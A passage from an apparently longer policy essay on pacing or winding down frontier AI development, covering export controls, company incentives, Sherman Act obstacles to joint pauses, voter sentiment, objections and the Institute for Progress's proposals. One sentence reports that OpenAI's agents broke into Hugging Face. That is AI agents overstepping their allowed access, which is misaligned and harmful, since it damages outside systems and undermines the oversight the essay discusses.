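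Another response to the fear of losing the lead is to hold China back. 凤凰网's *人类可能控制不住AI了，两大巨头接连发出警告* (2026) describes three export-control bills that Amodei supports. They would track exported Nvidia chips more closely, tighten sales of chipmaking equipment and ban some sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for 18 months. Members of Congress are trying to add them to a defence bill that must pass before the end of the year. Such controls would make it safer for the United States to pace its own development. But they might make China less willing to let American inspectors count its chips, and a wind-down would require those inspections.

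China's president, Xi Jinping, has spoken much more warmly about cooperation. In July he said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create new injustices, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also wants AI to stay under human control, with laws, technical monitoring and early-warning systems, according to *Trump odmieta medzinárodné regulácie AI* (2026) from the Slovak news agency SITA.

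None of these remarks commits China to slowing down or removing anything. Xi also promotes open-source AI, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. His point about unequal access is a serious objection to any cut that would fix China's compute well below America's. Narrowing that gap over time would partly answer the objection, as would guaranteeing access to AI services.

### Companies and investors

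A developer expects to lose customers to its rivals if it slows down alone. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every AI company to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the request, but no company paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives an example from aviation, where pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max.

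The pauses of 2026 show that restraint is possible despite competition, but they were short. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI wants common standards so that companies aren't penalized for taking longer over safety.

Public listings add shareholders who expect growth. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November, the largest offering in history, UA.News reports. Eleven days later it announced the six-week delay to its next model, and its shares rose by about 7%. But the shares were recovering from a fall the week before, and there were rumours of an advance in cryptography, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, so the rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay. Shareholders might react very differently to a law that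 took a fifth of the company's computing power every year.

Companies also resist because of capital they have yet to spend. In October, Meta announced a plan to raise nearly $100 billion in its first sale of new shares since it went public in 2012. Dina Powell McCormick, who has led Meta's lobbying in Washington, said in November that every large data-centre company was considering building abroad because of obstacles at home. Trump threatened to penalise companies that build abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*. The threat to move abroad would be less persuasive if limits applied to chips when they leave the factory, wherever the buyer wanted to install them.

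Others in the industry doubt that there is an emergency. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI czar, accepts that loss of control and job losses are legitimate worries, but he said in May 2025 that companies had hyped them far beyond the evidence (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). More than a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which weakens his claim about the evidence for loss of control but doesn't show that a catastrophe is near.

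### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause in AI development looks a lot like one.

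Courts may not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act itself. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

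Felstead's analysis implies that the legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Practical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses by itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals can overtake it |
| Each company signs separately with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | Moderate | One company's failed test still limits another's output |
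| Companies formally agree to pause together | High | The terms that make the pause work also prove the agreement |
| A law requires every company to pause | Low | Congress has to pass it |

The third row is a problem for anyone designing a joint cut, because the notification, verification and penalties for defecting that make the cut credible are also what a plaintiff would present to the court. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, suggests that companies would be on safer legal ground if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own development timetable. But with separate timetables, they would no longer be coordinating the cut.

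Four consumers filed the first lawsuit on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on public statements and doesn't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some coordination would need a waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs present both remarks as signs that the companies knew the legal risk. They would still have to show that praising a rival's essay amounts to an agreement.

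Officials have mostly been unsympathetic to requests for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited worried companies to come and talk.

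Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate work on safety needs no exemption because the law already allows it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* partly agrees. Companies can probably share information about attacks and flaws, as official guidance from 2014 allows for cybersecurity, but an agreement about the pace of development is much closer to being illegal. Official guidance also wouldn't stop consumers from suing.

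A bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July would go further. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI if they notified the Justice Department first, without having to wait for approval. Companies that were sued would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the agreement served any other purpose. The Attorney General could still ask a court to block an agreement that was likely to increase overall risk, for instance by letting a more reckless developer get ahead. A matching House bill began with five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

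The exemption covers dangers such as biological weapons, theft by hostile states and AI that escapes human control, but not unemployment. It doesn't mention chips, so companies that agreed to retire hardware would have to argue that they were limiting training or use. Their notices would stay secret, so a smaller competitor would find it hard to learn what the largest firms had agreed.

Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at defined thresholds, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with each other. Antitrust is therefore a serious obstacle to a wind-down that companies organise among themselves, but a much smaller one if Congress orders it.

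### Users and voters

Users have had little reason to resist, because most proposals, including MIRI's draft, the AI Futures Project's stopgap and the hardwired pause, keep inference running. This is politically sensible, and it protects the hospitals and businesses that would have no time to find a replacement if inference stopped.

People come to depend more on AI as inference keeps growing. If an existing model later proved dangerous and governments had to reduce inference, society would be less able to cope with the loss. Governments could decide in advance which services would keep their compute, much as electricity companies protect hospitals during a shortage.

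Voters are a different matter, because data centres affect even people who never use AI. Superville and Tang report growing alarm in both parties about farmland, water and electricity bills. Many communities were trying to block data centres, and candidates from both parties were distancing themselves from the projects. In November the Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections. According to The Business Times, these results and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely.

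This is indirect evidence of support for limits, because people vote on many issues at once and someone who objects to a nearby data centre may still want faster AI. Local opposition fits a freeze on construction better than the removal of working chips. Removal would offer these voters something too, since retiring 3 million H100-equivalents would free enough electricity for about 2.6 million American homes, at OpenAI's ratio of power to chips.

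### Objections of principle

#### Lost benefits

Some objections would stand even if nobody's profits or power were at stake. One is that delaying AI also delays whatever good it would do. In October, for example, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight kinds of task, in some cases by a factor of ten or more. Faster progress in medicine would matter far more.

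The disagreement over delay depends more on whether delay makes AI safer than on how large AI's benefits are. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would prevent 5% of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to roughly 3 million additional deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than were lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at several per cent, and thinks a year of safety work would noticeably reduce it, should accept the delay, while someone who expects the delay to help a less careful developer take the lead should reject it.

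Exemptions such as the one for medical technology in MIRI's draft can reduce the loss, though each gives developers another category to argue over.

#### A captured or abusive regulator

Sacks calls the proposed federal oversight a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. He predicts that models would wait years for approval, as some drugs and aircraft do, while China won the AI race. He was still calling Amodei's plan regulatory capture in December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big business does not need to capture these regulations because it originated them.

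Queues are a real drawback, but the comparison with aviation also supports the other side. In an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, former Homeland Security official Nick Reese points out that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes.

Doing without a regulator wouldn't prevent abuse either. The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI came through existing powers and private pressure. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman consider this method less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary regulation. Ramzanali and Lenhart would create an expert agency instead. In a wind-down, officials would decide whose chips to switch off, and a favour could be worth billions of dollars. A published formula, like the one behind the compute floors, would leave them less room for favours.

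#### Entrenching the largest firms

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to a handful of powerful companies in one country agreeing on how fast everyone may advance. A freeze is especially open to this objection because it would keep the current leaders ahead.

A reduction in compute doesn't have to preserve the largest developers' lead. If a government had limited each developer to 600,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025, OpenAI would have lost 66% of its compute, Anthropic 50% and SpaceXAI 2%, by Epoch AI's estimates, while smaller developers would have lost nothing. An equal percentage cut would have kept their ranking the same. A company that supports the percentage cut but opposes the ceiling may be protecting its position, though it could also have honest reasons, such as a large customer base.

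#### Suspicion about motives

Sacks has questioned Anthropic's "agenda" since 2025. He also suggested that someone orchestrated the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose warning began the latest debate, according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. The suspicion isn't absurd, because leading companies gain if rules keep others from catching up, and AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, as Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

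Sacrifices are better evidence of a company's motives than speeches. Anthropic delayed its model without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which suggests it wasn't trying to protect a lead. But outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic lost by the delay.

Employees of AI companies have also asked governments to pace frontier development, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They know the technology well, and those who own shares could lose money from a slowdown, so their support is hard to dismiss as a corporate tactic. But it doesn't prove them right about the danger, and those who signed may not be typical of AI company employees.

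### The Institute for Progress and its conditions

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, partly supports the employees' case. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They are less sure how much it would speed up AI or how dangerous that would be, and they aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm.

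Fist and colleagues therefore recommend preparing now but delaying restrictions until a company's automated research crosses one of the risk thresholds described earlier. Incentives would push the company to redirect its resources only after that point. They argue that this plan will be impossible later unless preparation starts now. They also worry that without a plan, a political backlash could produce crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

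Every measure they recommend has to meet five criteria. The table applies those criteria, roughly, to two of the measures discussed in earlier sections:

| IFP's criterion | Moving research compute to customers and safety work | Retiring a tenth of all chips |
|---|---|---|
| Target only work that could do serious, irreversible harm | Mostly meets it | Fails; the cut reaches every use |
| Avoid slowing the spread of existing AI | Meets it | Fails, unless owners take the cut from research |
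| Cost little if the danger proves unreal | Partly meets it | Fails; the chips alone could cost tens of billions of dollars |
| Avoid penalising cautious companies and countries | Meets it if rivals face the same rule | Meets it if rivals cut too |
| Avoid creating a regulator that others could misuse | Depends on how much auditors have to judge | Easier to meet, because inspectors mostly count |

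Voluntary pauses fail the fourth criterion because pausing puts a company at a disadvantage and benefits less careful rivals. IFP would also try to extend the American lead over China, to gain time and strengthen the US position in negotiations.

Most of the 23 recommendations are modest. AI companies would voluntarily publish more about how far they have automated their research. Congress would require them to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and disclose how they manage the risks. The proposed FRONTIER Act includes some of these requirements, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents and regular confidential reports on the risks of models that companies use internally. IFP opposes a legal duty to publish the science behind AI progress, partly because some breakthroughs could help foreign competitors.

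The thresholds are the difficulty, because officials still have to define them and companies hold most of the information they need. If AI research sped up suddenly, a company might pass the dangerous level before anyone had confirmed it. A government that waits for proof also lets the stock of chips grow. Still, a wind-down would need the better verification technology and greater government expertise that IFP's programme includes. People who want deep cuts therefore have good reason to support the preparations, even if they think the thresholds will come too late.

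### Delays and reversals in practice

Delay was the more common outcome in 2026. Garekar (2026) wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that a divided Congress was unlikely to pass major safety legislation before a serious incident. The midterms have improved the odds, but a bill still needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. According to Tam in *United States*, several bipartisan proposals for audits and emergency shutdowns had yet to become law by late November. California already requires safety disclosures, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Neither state's law reduces compute or capabilities, and Congress could override both. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

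The restrictions that were reversed had rested on one person's or company's decision. The June limits on Anthropic and OpenAI lasted only weeks, and Trump had earlier revoked Biden's compute threshold. The consumers suing over the alleged slowdown want an injunction, so a court could also end a joint pause already under way.

This leaves designers with a hard choice, because the measures that avoid delay are the easiest to reverse. An executive order or voluntary pause can start within days, but a new president or chief executive can end it just as fast. A statute takes much longer to pass but is harder to repeal. Governments could use quick measures for a freeze, which is easy to undo, and pass a law before they start retiring chips. Paying owners as they hand over their chips would also weaken their case for getting them back.
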